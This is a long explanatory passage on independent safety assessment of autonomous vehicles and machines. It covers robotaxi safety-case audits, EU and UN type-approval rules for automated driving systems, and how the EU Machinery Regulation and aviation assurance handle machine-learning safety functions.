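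The assessor then interviews people who do the work. A night-shift operator mentions that calls sometimes queue when several taxis need help at once. If nobody answers within 60 seconds, the taxi pulls over by itself. The safety case doesn't mention this timeout, and the 12-second average doesn't show the few calls that take more than a minute. The assessor should speak to both managers and operators, because managers may know the policy but never have seen the queue. Aurora says that when TÜV SÜD audited its safety management system in 2024, the interviews included its chief executive.

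Next the assessor asks to witness a test on the current software. Staff smear mud over half the lens, place a dummy beside the car and leave the call unanswered. After a minute, the taxi starts to move. The assessor confirms the software version and copies the log before anyone processes it.

The assessor tells the company about the problem the same day and then records a finding. The finding identifies the claim and software version, describes the test, and explains why the result contradicts the claim. It also states what the company must show before the assessor will close it. The assessor should not propose a detailed design for the repair, because they would later have to judge their own idea.

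The company removes the timeout. The assessor repeats the muddy-lens test, which the taxi now passes, and then looks for other claims that depended on the timeout. One is that a stopped taxi clears the lane within two minutes, so that it doesn't hold up emergency vehicles. That claim is now false on busy nights. The finding stays open until the company has enough operators or another safe way to move the car.

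### The report and the release decision

The ISA Working Group recommends letting the client comment on a draft report, but not veto it or require changes. The client can then point out a wrong version number, for example, but can't remove an unwelcome finding. The final report should describe what the assessor examined and how, list the open and closed findings, and state which conclusions are based on a sample. Koopman adds in *Independence and Safety* that UL 4600 requires disclosing potential conflicts of interest and the grounds for considering the assessors competent.

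Koopman also asks whether the assessor puts a negative verdict in writing, or gives it verbally so that no record exists if something goes wrong later. He asks, too, whether the verdict stops the release or senior managers can ignore it. He argues that if a company requires a positive assessment before release, the pressure to meet a launch date becomes pressure to pass the assessment.

That would be an improvement only if the assessor can resist pressure from managers who can't launch without a favourable report. Before the assessment starts, the taxi company should decide which kinds of finding will block the release and who may overrule the assessor. Anyone who overrules the assessor should have to sign a written explanation.

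### What the published audits covered

The public record consists mostly of companies' announcements. Gatik (2025), Waymo and Aurora have each announced an outside review of a safety case or of the work behind it. Einride, a Swedish developer of driverless lorries without cabs, has also announced one in *Independently assessing the Safety Case for our Autonomous Trucks*.

| Developer and date | Assessor | What the assessor examined | Criteria | Duration | What appeared in public |
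|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatik, April 2025 | TÜV SÜD | The approach to developing the safety case and to functional safety | TÜV SÜD's own Autonomous Vehicle Conformity Framework | Not stated | A press release, then a corrected version |
| Waymo, November 2025 | TÜV SÜD | The processes for managing and assessing the safety case; separately, remote assistance | For the safety case, the AVSC best practice and ISO 15026-2 | "Several months" | A blog post |
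| Aurora, June 2026 | Edge Case | The structure of the whole safety case and a sample of its claims | NHTSA's safety elements, UL 4600, ISO 26262, the AVSC best practice and others | Three months | A press release |
| Einride, undated | Research Institutes of Sweden (RISE) | The safety case, organisational processes and governance | Scope set by the Swedish regulator's trial scheme; vehicle safety and cybersecurity standards | Not stated | A web page; the result also went to the regulator |

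The reviews differ most in whether the assessor examined how a company manages its safety case or checked that the claims in it are true. TÜV SÜD read Waymo's policies on creating claims and identifying evidence, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. Such an audit can establish that every claim has suitable evidence assigned to it and a process for keeping it up to date, but not that Waymo's cars detect pedestrians reliably. An official who has to answer the Center for Auto Safety's question about whether a safety case has passed an independent audit could easily confuse the two kinds of review.

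A process audit is still worth having. A judgement that the claims are true applies to one software version, while a sound process should help the company notice when a later version makes a claim false. Ideally, a buyer or regulator would see both kinds of review.

Edge Case came closer to judging the claims themselves when it reviewed Aurora, whose chief executive sits on Edge Case's board. It announced that Aurora's claims were "backed by hard facts", but did not say how many it had sampled or how it had chosen them. The earlier arithmetic applies if it examined 50 at random, but its conclusion deserves much more weight if it examined 300, including all those about severe injuries.

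RISE gave the most direct verdict on a product, reporting "satisfactory safety" for the intended design and ODD of Einride's vehicles. This supported the company's plans for trials. Einride also acknowledged that its processes still had to develop to fully meet the new European type-approval rules.

Gatik (2025) first announced that TÜV SÜD had "independently validated" its safety case evaluation and functional safety work. Its corrected press release describes a "preliminary assessment" of Gatik's approach and a "progress checkpoint". Gatik gave no reason for the correction beyond "multiple revisions". A customer who read only the original could reasonably have believed that TÜV SÜD had finished assessing the safety case.

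Gatik's *Moving at the Speed of Safety* (2025) calls the result a "flawless progress report". It lists six subjects that TÜV SÜD was to assess, including cybersecurity and compliance with UL 4600, and reports a review of Gatik's approach in two areas. It also describes a sensible division of labour, in which Edge Case supports Gatik's development work and TÜV SÜD assesses it.

A company's claim that its review was the first of its kind does not show how thorough the review was. Motional (2022) described a TÜV SÜD endorsement from 2020 as "first-of-its-kind". Aurora used the same phrase for its 2024 audit, and Gatik called its 2025 review an "industry-first". Driving scores also cause confusion. *Kodiak's self-driving trucks achieve top score in Nauto driver safety evaluation* (Awan, 2025) reports that Kodiak received the highest score in an assessment of safe driving performance. Such a score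 could be evidence for one claim in a safety case, but an assessor can award it without examining the rest of the argument.

### Favourable summaries and trade secrets

All four companies published a favourable result, but none published the full report, the number of claims examined or a list of findings. A developer that pays for an assessment and dislikes the outcome can usually keep it private, so the public can't tell whether four out of four assessments went well or four out of ten. Koopman (2024) lists redacting and withholding information among industry practices that degrade trust.

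Developers can object that a full report would expose trade secrets, and some findings would. A competitor would learn a good deal about the detector's sensors and software from a finding that it first detects pedestrians at 15 metres. Someone could also use a finding about the muddy lens to disable a taxi, at least until the company fixed the problem.

This reply doesn't justify withholding everything. As well as the software version, ODD and edition of each standard, the taxi company could safely publish:

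- the total number of claims, how many the assessor examined, and how the assessor chose them
- the number of serious findings, and how many remained open at release
- the subjects that the assessor did not examine
- a conclusion in the assessor's own words.

The company could give the full report, including confidential details, to a regulator or an important customer under a confidentiality agreement. It could also let outsiders examine the argument without the evidence, as Aurora does by publishing its safety case framework. DeepMind published both its argument and its evaluations, which allowed reviewers who had little contact with the company to find and publish faults in its safety case.

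## Getting a road vehicle through government approval

A company needs approval from a government authority to put a driverless taxi on a European road, even if it has a favourable report from a private assessor. The authority can inspect the company's files, run its own tests and refuse approval.

### The two routes

Manufacturers in the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom use type approval. The manufacturer applies to an authority, such as Germany's KBA, with documents and representative vehicles. A technical service often carries out the detailed checks. Once the authority approves the type, the manufacturer can build more vehicles of the same design without submitting each one.

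Under American self-certification, an ordinary car does not need federal approval before it is used as a driverless taxi. New designs reach the road sooner, but a mistake that an authority could have found in the documents may go unnoticed until the car is in traffic.

Two international treaties follow the same division. Countries in the 1958 Agreement recognise each other's type approvals. The 1998 Agreement lets countries share technical requirements without recognising each other's approvals, so self-certifying countries can join it. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 Agreement, while the EU, Japan and the UK belong to both.

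### The European procedure

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets out how an authority approves the ADS of a fully automated vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it with effect from 24 March 2026. The rules cover three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. The taxi comes under the first.

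Driverless vehicles reach the EU market through a small-series scheme, which exempts them from some ordinary vehicle rules but caps registrations at 1,500 per type per year. The 2026 amendment prepares for lifting the cap, but only for valet parking. Member states can still regulate driverless vehicles in traffic and in local transport services, so the taxi company may need further permission before its approved vehicles carry passengers in a particular city. The regulation also forbids the remote operator to drive the vehicle, though the operator may ask it to stop or confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes while stationary. A company that relies on remote driving would have to change its design.

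#### Information document

The application starts with an information document in which the company describes the ODD, the sensors and computers, the safety concept, the validation results and how uncertain they are, and the data the vehicle records. The company attaches the operating manual and declares that the ADS is free of unreasonable safety risks.

The company gives the authority a longer documentation package, which the authority must keep available for at least ten years after production ends. The company keeps the most sensitive material, such as its hazard analysis, but must let officials inspect it, for example at the company's offices. This addresses much of the worry about trade secrets, because officials can read about a sensor's weaknesses without taking a copy.

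#### Audit of the safety management system

The authority or its technical service next audits the company's SMS. The European Commission requires processes for design, testing, tracking failures, releasing software and collecting data from vehicles in use. The company must also audit its own processes periodically, for example every two years, using people independent of the work.

An auditor can learn a lot by following one problem through the company. Suppose a remote operator reported that a taxi had stopped across a tram line. The auditor would ask whether the report reached an engineer, who decided what to do about it, which software version contained the fix and how the company tested it. A well-written procedure manual is of little use if nobody reads such reports.

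A company that passes receives a certificate of compliance, valid for at most three years. The authority can check the SMS again at any time, and must withdraw the certificate if it finds major problems that the company doesn't address immediately. The company could then lose its vehicle approvals as well. KBA's *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function* lists the certificate as a precondition for small-series approval.

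The European Commission's 2026 amendment widened the manufacturer's duty to control its partners. The original text referred to suppliers, but the duty now covers any organisation involved in developing, making or deploying the ADS, including service providers and parts of the manufacturer's own group. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to car makers, went through an SMS audit in March 2026. Such an audit can give a car maker evidence about its supplier's processes, but the car maker's own processes still need checking because the audit can't show that the car maker will act when the supplier warns it about a defect.

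#### Safety concept and scenarios

The safety concept describes how the vehicle stays free of unreasonable risk, both when a part fails and when everything works but the situation is difficult. The European Commission expects analysis from possible accidents back to the design and from design faults forward to possible accidents. Officials then spot-check whether the argument is logical and whether the company has built what it describes.

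The company has to show that, compared with manual driving, the vehicle doesn't increase risk either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. A taxi that prevented 20 rear-end collisions but caused five more collisions with cyclists could meet the overall requirement and still fail because of the added risk to cyclists. UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks, but a company that has done only that will also have to break the total down by scenario.

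Scenarios fall into three groups: ordinary traffic, critical situations such as a sudden obstacle or low sun in the cameras, and failures of the vehicle or its ADS. The regulation gives figures for a minimum set. If another road user cuts in front of the vehicle, the ADS must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is at least

v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the difference in speed, β the braking rate, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a vehicle whose passengers wear seat belts, the regulation sets these at 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. If a car travelling 60 km/h slower cuts in, the limit is 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres. For a shuttle with standing passengers it is 3.63 seconds, or about 61 metres, because the shuttle can't brake as hard without throwing people over. The requirement applies only if the other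 road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

The pedestrian requirements allow for some collisions. At up to 60 km/h, the ADS must avoid anyone in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If a parked van hides the pedestrian, the ADS must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact. A taxi travelling at 56 km/h (35 mph) could therefore hit a child at 36 km/h (22 mph) and still meet that requirement. The company must also show that the overall risk is acceptable, and slowing down beside parked vans may be the easiest way to do so.

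A manufacturer may depart from some of these figures if it documents its own assumptions and supports them with data from vehicles in service. It must also add scenarios for its ODD. If the taxi depends on a remote operator, those scenarios must include failures of the remote service, such as the unanswered call in the muddy-lens test.

The regulation is weaker on the qualifications of those who review all this. Assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448, the forerunner of ISO 21448, and able to make the link to cybersecurity. The clause does not mention machine learning, so a technical service could satisfy it without having anyone who has trained a detector. The taxi company should ask about machine learning experience before choosing a technical service.

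#### Simulation tools

A company that uses simulation in its validation must write a simulation handbook. The European Commission wants to know which version of the simulator produced each result, what data the company used to calibrate it, which settings affect the results most, and how closely the simulator matches reality. The company must also estimate the uncertainty in the results and leave a safety margin. If in simulation the vehicle first detects a pedestrian at 40 metres, give or take 10, a cautious company would use 30 metres in its argument.

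The authority can run physical tests to check the simulator, but it has less power over the people who operate it. The manufacturer shows how it ensures their competence, for example by following the quality standard ISO 9001, and the authority may not substitute its own judgement of their expertise. An official who thinks the simulation team is too inexperienced would do better to look for differences between its results and those from track tests.

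#### The authority's own tests

An approval can't rest on simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, leaving out those that don't apply to the ODD. The track tests include staying in lane for at least five minutes, changing lanes, and avoiding stationary and crossing pedestrians. Testers also lay down a harmless object, such as a manhole cover, to see whether the vehicle brakes too hard for it. The road tests check how the vehicle handles junctions and road works, and whether it obeys police officers.

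The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and position, so the manufacturer can't prepare for one exact run. Testers also simulate faults in individual units and take the vehicle to the edge of its operational design domain (ODD). They look for unpredictable behaviour and for vehicles that block the road by stopping too often, a problem San Francisco's firefighters have encountered.

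JRC (2025), a report from the Commission's research centre, gives authorities further guidance on these tests and on the ODD. It supplements an earlier Commission report, which CCAM's *Interpretation of EU Regulation on the Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems* describes as a technical interpretation with six appendices of examples. Experts from a working group on motor vehicles contributed to both reports so that authorities across the EU would apply the regulation in the same way.

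The 2026 amendment sets separate tests for valet parking. The vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anyone or anything in its path. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in eight positions, including behind a curve and near the top and bottom of a ramp. The European Commission defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and lets the manufacturer specify it. If a system can't detect a crawling toddler, its maker could specify a standing child and pass. The authority should ask who uses the car park before it accepts the manufacturer's choice.

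#### The certificate

The certificate records the ODD, the maximum speed and the software identification, which matters when the manufacturer changes the software. Its annexes include the test results, the SMS certificate, and a list of the countries and areas where the manufacturer has declared that the ADS complies with local traffic rules. The European Commission leaves the manufacturer responsible for safety throughout the life of the system, including for reporting what happens on the road.

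### UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving: UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 Agreement and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 under the 1998 Agreement. The drafters intended both to have the same technical requirements. Twelve parties, including the EU, China, Japan and the United States, voted for the GTR, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

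| | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | UN Regulation 185 | GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Sets the rules for approving an ADS in the EU | Sets the rules for approvals that other parties to the 1958 Agreement recognise | Gives parties to the 1998 Agreement a text to bring into national law |
| Main safety benchmark | No more risk than manual driving in comparable services and situations | No unreasonable risk, and at least the level of a competent and careful human driver | The same as UN Regulation 185 |
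| Position in early December 2026 | In force, as amended in March 2026 | Adopted by the forum; objection period still running | Established on 24 June 2026; binds manufacturers only where national law adopts it |

Regulation 185 will take effect about 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the treaty object. The formal treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so. A party that objects, or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation from the day it takes effect, isn't bound by it then. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier date, reporting in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month.

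#### What the manufacturer submits and the assessor checks

The manufacturer must have a safety management system, which an assessor audits, and a safety case showing that the automated driving system can perform the whole driving task safely. It validates the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and must show that each test environment is credible. It also needs a way to monitor the vehicles after release and an onboard system to store safety-relevant data. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

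The forum's members understood that this differs from ordinary vehicle testing. According to the session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the SMS, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley's briefing on the draft GTR, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also contrasts the safety case with a single "bright-line" performance measure.

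The assessor's physical tests are therefore confirmatory, meaning that they check whether the vehicle behaves as the safety case claims. A good result supports the safety argument but does not replace it. Suppose the taxi company predicts from simulation that its car will stop 10 metres short of a dummy, but on the track it stops 3 metres short. The car would pass a simple collision test, but the 7-metre difference is a problem in a confirmatory test because the same simulator may have produced the evidence for hundreds of other claims.

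#### The guidance document

A separate guidance and interpretation document explains what evidence might satisfy each requirement. It covers SMS audits, the structure of a safety case, confirmatory tests, simulation and reporting. It adds no duties, and GlobalAutoRegs notes that the regulations remain the only authoritative texts. The experts settled nearly 60 requests for changes to the document at a meeting in July 2026, and planned for the forum to adopt it in March 2027. Manufacturers preparing applications before then will be working from a draft.

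Some gaps are in the regulations themselves. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a list of mismatches in Regulation 185 that the UK submitted in September 2026. Some requirements in sections 6 and 7 have no matching assessment provision in section 8, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. The UK asked whether to align section 8, simplify it or remove it. Until the experts decide, the taxi company should address every requirement, including those that lack clear instructions for assessment.

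Japan told the same group of experts that end-to-end systems, in which one trained network does the whole driving task, may respond more flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy, but that it is difficult to see how they reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour or to find the cause of an accident. It proposed that the group identify the main issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then draft amendments. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its draft proposals, so companies may have to seek approval for such systems under general rules for several years.

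The UK and its approval authority have considered whether an authority could approve an ADS separately from the vehicle, as it already does with tyres and lights. A supplier such as Mobileye could then avoid repeating the same assessment for every car model. But the way an ADS drives depends on the vehicle's brakes and the position of its sensors. The UK paper also warned that the requirements would be hard to divide, that companies might withhold information from each other, and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

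### How good a driver the system must be

The central principle of the UN rules is that the ADS must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The European Commission instead defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD.

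The difference matters because the average for all drivers includes careless ones. Suppose human taxi drivers in a city injure 40 people per 10 million miles, while the careful ones among them injure 28. An ADS that injured 34 would meet the EU definition if the authority compared it with all drivers, but it would fall short of the UN benchmark. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the EU regulation also directs manufacturers to take account of data on competent and careful driving when setting acceptance criteria.

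In a footnote to the EU regulation, the Commission suggests a figure for those criteria of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. At an average of 25 miles per hour, this is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the US rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. The Commission calls the figure indicative and lets manufacturers use other measures.

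Nobody can confirm such a figure by testing before approval, so the authority can judge only the argument behind it. To show the figure with 95 per cent confidence, a fleet would have to run for about 30 million hours without a death. If the company registered its full yearly quota of 1,500 taxis and each ran for 12 hours a day, this would take more than four and a half years.

The UN benchmark is also difficult to measure because no official list of competent and careful drivers exists. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes new wording that the UK proposed for the guidance document in May 2026. The manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the benchmark, allowing for national differences. It could compare the ADS with a reference driver, a model of how a good human driver would react, or check whether the ADS behaves as a careful driver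 would, for instance by slowing near a school.

A manufacturer that designs the reference driver can make it easy for the automated driving system (ADS) to outperform. At 35 miles per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels almost 8 metres further before braking than one who takes 1 second. In some scenarios, that distance determines whether the reference driver hits a pedestrian, and therefore whether the ADS is allowed to. An assessor should ask for the source of the reaction time and check whether a quicker reference driver changes the result.

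### National routes

#### The United States

The US vote for the GTR did not change what an American manufacturer must do. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 Agreement is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of a GTR into its own rules. A party that decides it can't gives written notice of the reason. In January, NHTSA asked the public whether the draft was technically sound, whether it conflicted with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and how it might affect innovation.

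NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists the consultation among the documents that NHTSA gave to the UN group. Possible chapters include safety cases, SMSs, remote assistance, behaviour after a crash and dealings with emergency responders. The GTR covers similar subjects, but a company can ignore voluntary guidance without breaking federal law. Congress has also considered legislation, including the BUILD America 250 Act, and a company should keep its plans separate from what a bill might later require.

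States control more of what happens before launch than the federal government does. In California, a company that meets every federal requirement still needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test and deploy driverless vehicles on public roads, and authorisation from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

#### The United Kingdom

As a party to the 1958 Agreement, the UK can grant and recognise approvals under Regulation 185. In *UN automated driving regulation*, Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to help make it easier to introduce automated vehicles there. Domestic law adds further steps. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving and a named company takes responsibility for how it drives. The Act's safety principles also refer to "careful and competent" human drivers, so much of one safety case should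 serve for both UN approval and UK authorisation. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey.

#### China

China helped lead the work on the GTR and voted for it. Its delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that China was basing a national regulation on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to the report on GlobalAutoRegs. Since China hasn't joined the 1958 Agreement, it doesn't have to recognise approvals that European authorities grant under Regulation 185. A foreign manufacturer can probably reuse much of its safety case in China but should expect extra requirements and a separate application.

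### Does safety-case review leave too much to judgement?

Critics of safety-case review can object that the authority has to make many decisions without a fixed limit to apply. Under the UN rules, the manufacturer explains what a competent and careful driver is, builds its argument around that driver and chooses much of the evidence. Officials may disagree about whether the result is convincing, whereas a crash test at least gives them the same measurement to work from.

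Mutual recognition makes this more serious. If 19 of 20 approval authorities are strict, a manufacturer has a reason to apply to the twentieth, and the other countries then have to deal with its decision. The factories in Gujarat had a similar choice when they picked their own pollution auditors. Technical services charge fees and may want the manufacturer to come back, although an authority isn't a private firm looking for its next contract.

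The usual objection to a fixed test is that developers can train for it. If every authority used the same dummy, walking at 5 km/h from the same side, engineers would collect thousands of recordings of it, and the car could pass without becoming much better at detecting a person in a wheelchair. Even when developers haven't trained for the test, passing it proves little about rare failures. A taxi that hits one dummy in every 100 has about a two-in-three chance of getting through 40 independent runs without hitting any.

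Fixed rules can also be wrong for situations that their authors didn't foresee. After a collision, the EU regulation requires the ADS to aim to stop and then to reach a safe stationary state, in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. It doesn't mention a person trapped under the vehicle. The robotaxi that struck a pedestrian, stopped and then pulled towards the side of the road might have satisfied a literal reading of this rule. An assessor reviewing the safety concept could ask where the injured person was, if they were free to look beyond the written rule.

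The argument for reviewing safety cases is therefore stronger on open roads, where no list of tests can cover everything a car will meet. Fixed limits are still useful there, because they prevent an official from waiving a basic requirement, such as braking for a pedestrian in plain view, on the strength of a persuasive safety case. The EU approach is better than either method alone because it combines a review of the whole safety case with fixed limits and lets the authority vary the tests.

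Better guidance can reduce inconsistency between authorities but not remove it. In October 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles held the first of a series of workshops where countries can compare how they apply Regulation 185 and the GTR. A more direct check would be to send the same safety case, with the company's name removed, to several authorities and see whether they raise the same objections. If one approves what the others reject, they could settle the difference before a manufacturer takes advantage of it.

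## Assessing autonomous machinery and aircraft

In the EU, the maker of a machine, such as a robot that carries shelves around a warehouse, usually assesses it and declares that it meets the law. An outside body examines only certain products. The robot needs no type approval because it isn't a road vehicle. By contrast, a public authority certifies an airliner's design before the aircraft enters service. Legislators and regulators in both fields are still writing the rules for learned components.

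### When a machine needs a notified body

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers industrial robots, driverless forklifts and most other machines with powered moving parts, but not cars. Every machine must meet the relevant health and safety requirements in Annex III. For most machines, the maker checks this itself, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.

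Some products also need assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor that a national government has authorised. The Regulation makes this compulsory where a safety function depends on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", whether the system is a safety component sold separately or is built into a machine. For a built-in system, the notified body examines only that system, and the maker assesses the rest of the machine.

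A safety function is one that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase it. Stopping for a person is a safety function, but finding the quickest route to the loading bay is not.

The term "self-evolving" is harder to interpret. Intertek (2025), a testing company with a commercial interest in how the term is read, points out that most models stop learning once deployed. It argues that a model trained before deployment can still count as self-evolving if it was designed to adapt its behaviour based on that training. On a narrower reading, the term covers only systems that keep changing during use.

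The narrower reading fits Annex III better, which refers to a machine's "learning phase" and the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. But the reasons for requiring a notified body fit the wider reading. They include a lack of standards and uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks, and both problems also exist for a detector that its maker has frozen before sale.

| Person detector | Sold separately | Built into its maker's own robot |
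|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning in use | Notified body compulsory | Notified body compulsory for the detection system |
| Frozen, on the wider reading | Notified body compulsory | Notified body compulsory for the detection system |
| Frozen, on the narrower reading | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement | Apparently the maker's own declaration |

The difference in the last row arises because the Regulation separately lists "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", whether or not they use machine learning, but the listing seems to cover only devices sold on their own. A supplier's frozen detector could therefore need an outside examination while an identical one built by the robot maker would not. That would be odd, because the warehouse workers face the same danger from both.

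The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, on subjects such as cybersecurity and seat belts. The Commission guide's editors had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The guide won't be legally binding, so a maker with a frozen detector should ask a notified body and the national market surveillance authority for written interpretations.

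### Harmonised standards and the AI Act

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity applies only to those requirements, so a robot whose emergency stop button meets a harmonised standard for such buttons gets no presumption for its person detector. A manufacturer that doesn't follow the standard has to show that its own solution satisfies the law.

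About 800 harmonised standards existed under the old directive, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). By April 2026, reviewers had nearly finished checking about 670 of them for use under the new Regulation. The Commission planned to restrict the presumption of conformity where a standard did not cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety.

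ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery risk assessment, is under revision. France objected that the draft would allow alternatives to physical guards where the Regulation requires guards. EN 50742 will cover protection against tampering and data corruption, and its drafters aimed to publish it in October 2026. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks. A robot maker can therefore find detailed standards for much of its machine, but people at the April meeting were concerned that existing standards only partly covered the AI requirements.

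The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own conformity assessment for high-risk systems. Under Article 43, if the AI is in a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a lift or medical device, the maker follows the product's existing procedure, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. These requirements include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. If the product law allows the maker to avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards, the maker can do so only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

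Machinery was due to follow this route until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 43 no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can gain the presumption of conformity with those requirements by following harmonised standards for the AI Act. The legislators cited delays in preparing those standards as a reason for postponing the Act's deadlines.

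| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation's product requirements apply, including the duty to use a notified body for certain products |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to listed uses such as biometric identification |
| 28 January 2028 | Notified bodies already working under other product laws, such as those for lifts, must have applied for designation under the AI Act |
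| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk requirements apply to AI in products; the new machinery requirements must apply by this date |

For up to 18 months, notified bodies will therefore examine learned safety functions without the detailed AI requirements. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* cautions that the effect of the change depends on what the Commission writes. A company that plans to sell the same robot in 2029 should already keep the records that the AI Act requires, because it may be unable to reconstruct later how it selected and labelled its training data.

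Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire. The European Commission explained to the expert group that if an already certified machine needs an AI assessment under the new Regulation, its maker can obtain a supplementary certificate covering the AI assessment only.

### A warehouse robot from classification to certificate

Suppose a company makes a robot that carries shelves at 2 metres per second through aisles where people work. The robot uses a machine-learning model to detect people in its camera images, and it stops when the model detects someone in its path. The company froze the model before sale.

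The company first decides whether the detector performs a safety function. Under the Machinery Regulation, an autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed, protected zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. The company can't enclose the aisles, so it relies on detection.

The company keeps the learned detector as a safeguard. If it fitted a conventional laser scanner to stop the robot for any obstacle and used the detector only to plan smoother routes, the detector would have no safety function and need no notified body. But this scanner sweeps a single plane near the floor and would miss someone leaning out from a raised platform. The company also adopts the wider reading of "self-evolving", because if it relied on the narrower one and authorities later disagreed, every robot it had sold would lack a compulsory certificate.

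Next it calculates how far away the detector must be able to find people. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s², so it travels 1.6 metres in the 1.3 seconds it needs to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 2.1 metres in that time. The detector must therefore find people at least 3.7 metres away.

The company puts this calculation in its technical file, along with the risk assessment, drawings, test results and a list of the standards it applied. Because the robot depends on sensor data for safety, the file also describes the data, the system's limitations, and how the company developed, tested and validated the system. A national authority can demand the source code or programming logic of the safety software if it needs them to check compliance.

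The company then chooses one of three procedures:

- In a type-examination, the notified body examines the design and a sample robot, and the maker ensures that later robots match it.
- Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves the maker's system for design and production, audits it periodically and may visit unexpectedly.
- In unit verification, the notified body examines an individual machine, which suits a one-off design.

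The company plans to build hundreds of identical robots, so it applies for type-examination. The notified body checks that the company has correctly applied any harmonised standards it used. No harmonised standard covers the detector, so the body has to judge whether the company's own solution meets the legal requirements.

The Regulation doesn't specify how many tests this takes. If the notified body stages 300 independent encounters with dummies and records no misses, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent. A robot that meets someone in its path ten times an hour could still miss a person every ten hours. The certificate therefore has to rest largely on the company's own data and on additional safeguards, such as a bumper that stops the robot on contact. The examiner should check whether the data include people who are kneeling, half hidden by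 pallets or wearing high-visibility vests, since SMIRK's safety mechanism mostly failed on a construction worker.

The examiner also checks the control system. The robot must stay within its defined task and movement space, and must not operate if its remote supervision function is inactive. It must keep a log of safety software versions for five years and data on its safety-related decisions for one year.

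If the robot passes, the company receives a certificate valid for up to five years, adds the notified body's number to the CE mark and keeps the file for at least ten years. If it fails, the notified body must give detailed reasons and tell other notified bodies about the refusal. When it applies, the company must also declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body. These rules make it harder to look for a lenient assessor. The company still chooses the notified body and normally pays its fee, as the factories in Gujarat once did, although the assessors' pay must not depend on their verdicts. The public can't see the evaluation report unless the company agrees.

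### Why aircraft assurance resists learned components

Aircraft engineers derive software requirements from the requirements of the whole aircraft, then trace them to the code and the code back to them, as car makers do for conventional software. Tracing back exposes code that serves no requirement and might do something unexpected in flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that this "flow-down" of requirements may not fully describe a learned component's behaviour. Tracing fails for such a component for the same reason it fails for a car's pedestrian detector.

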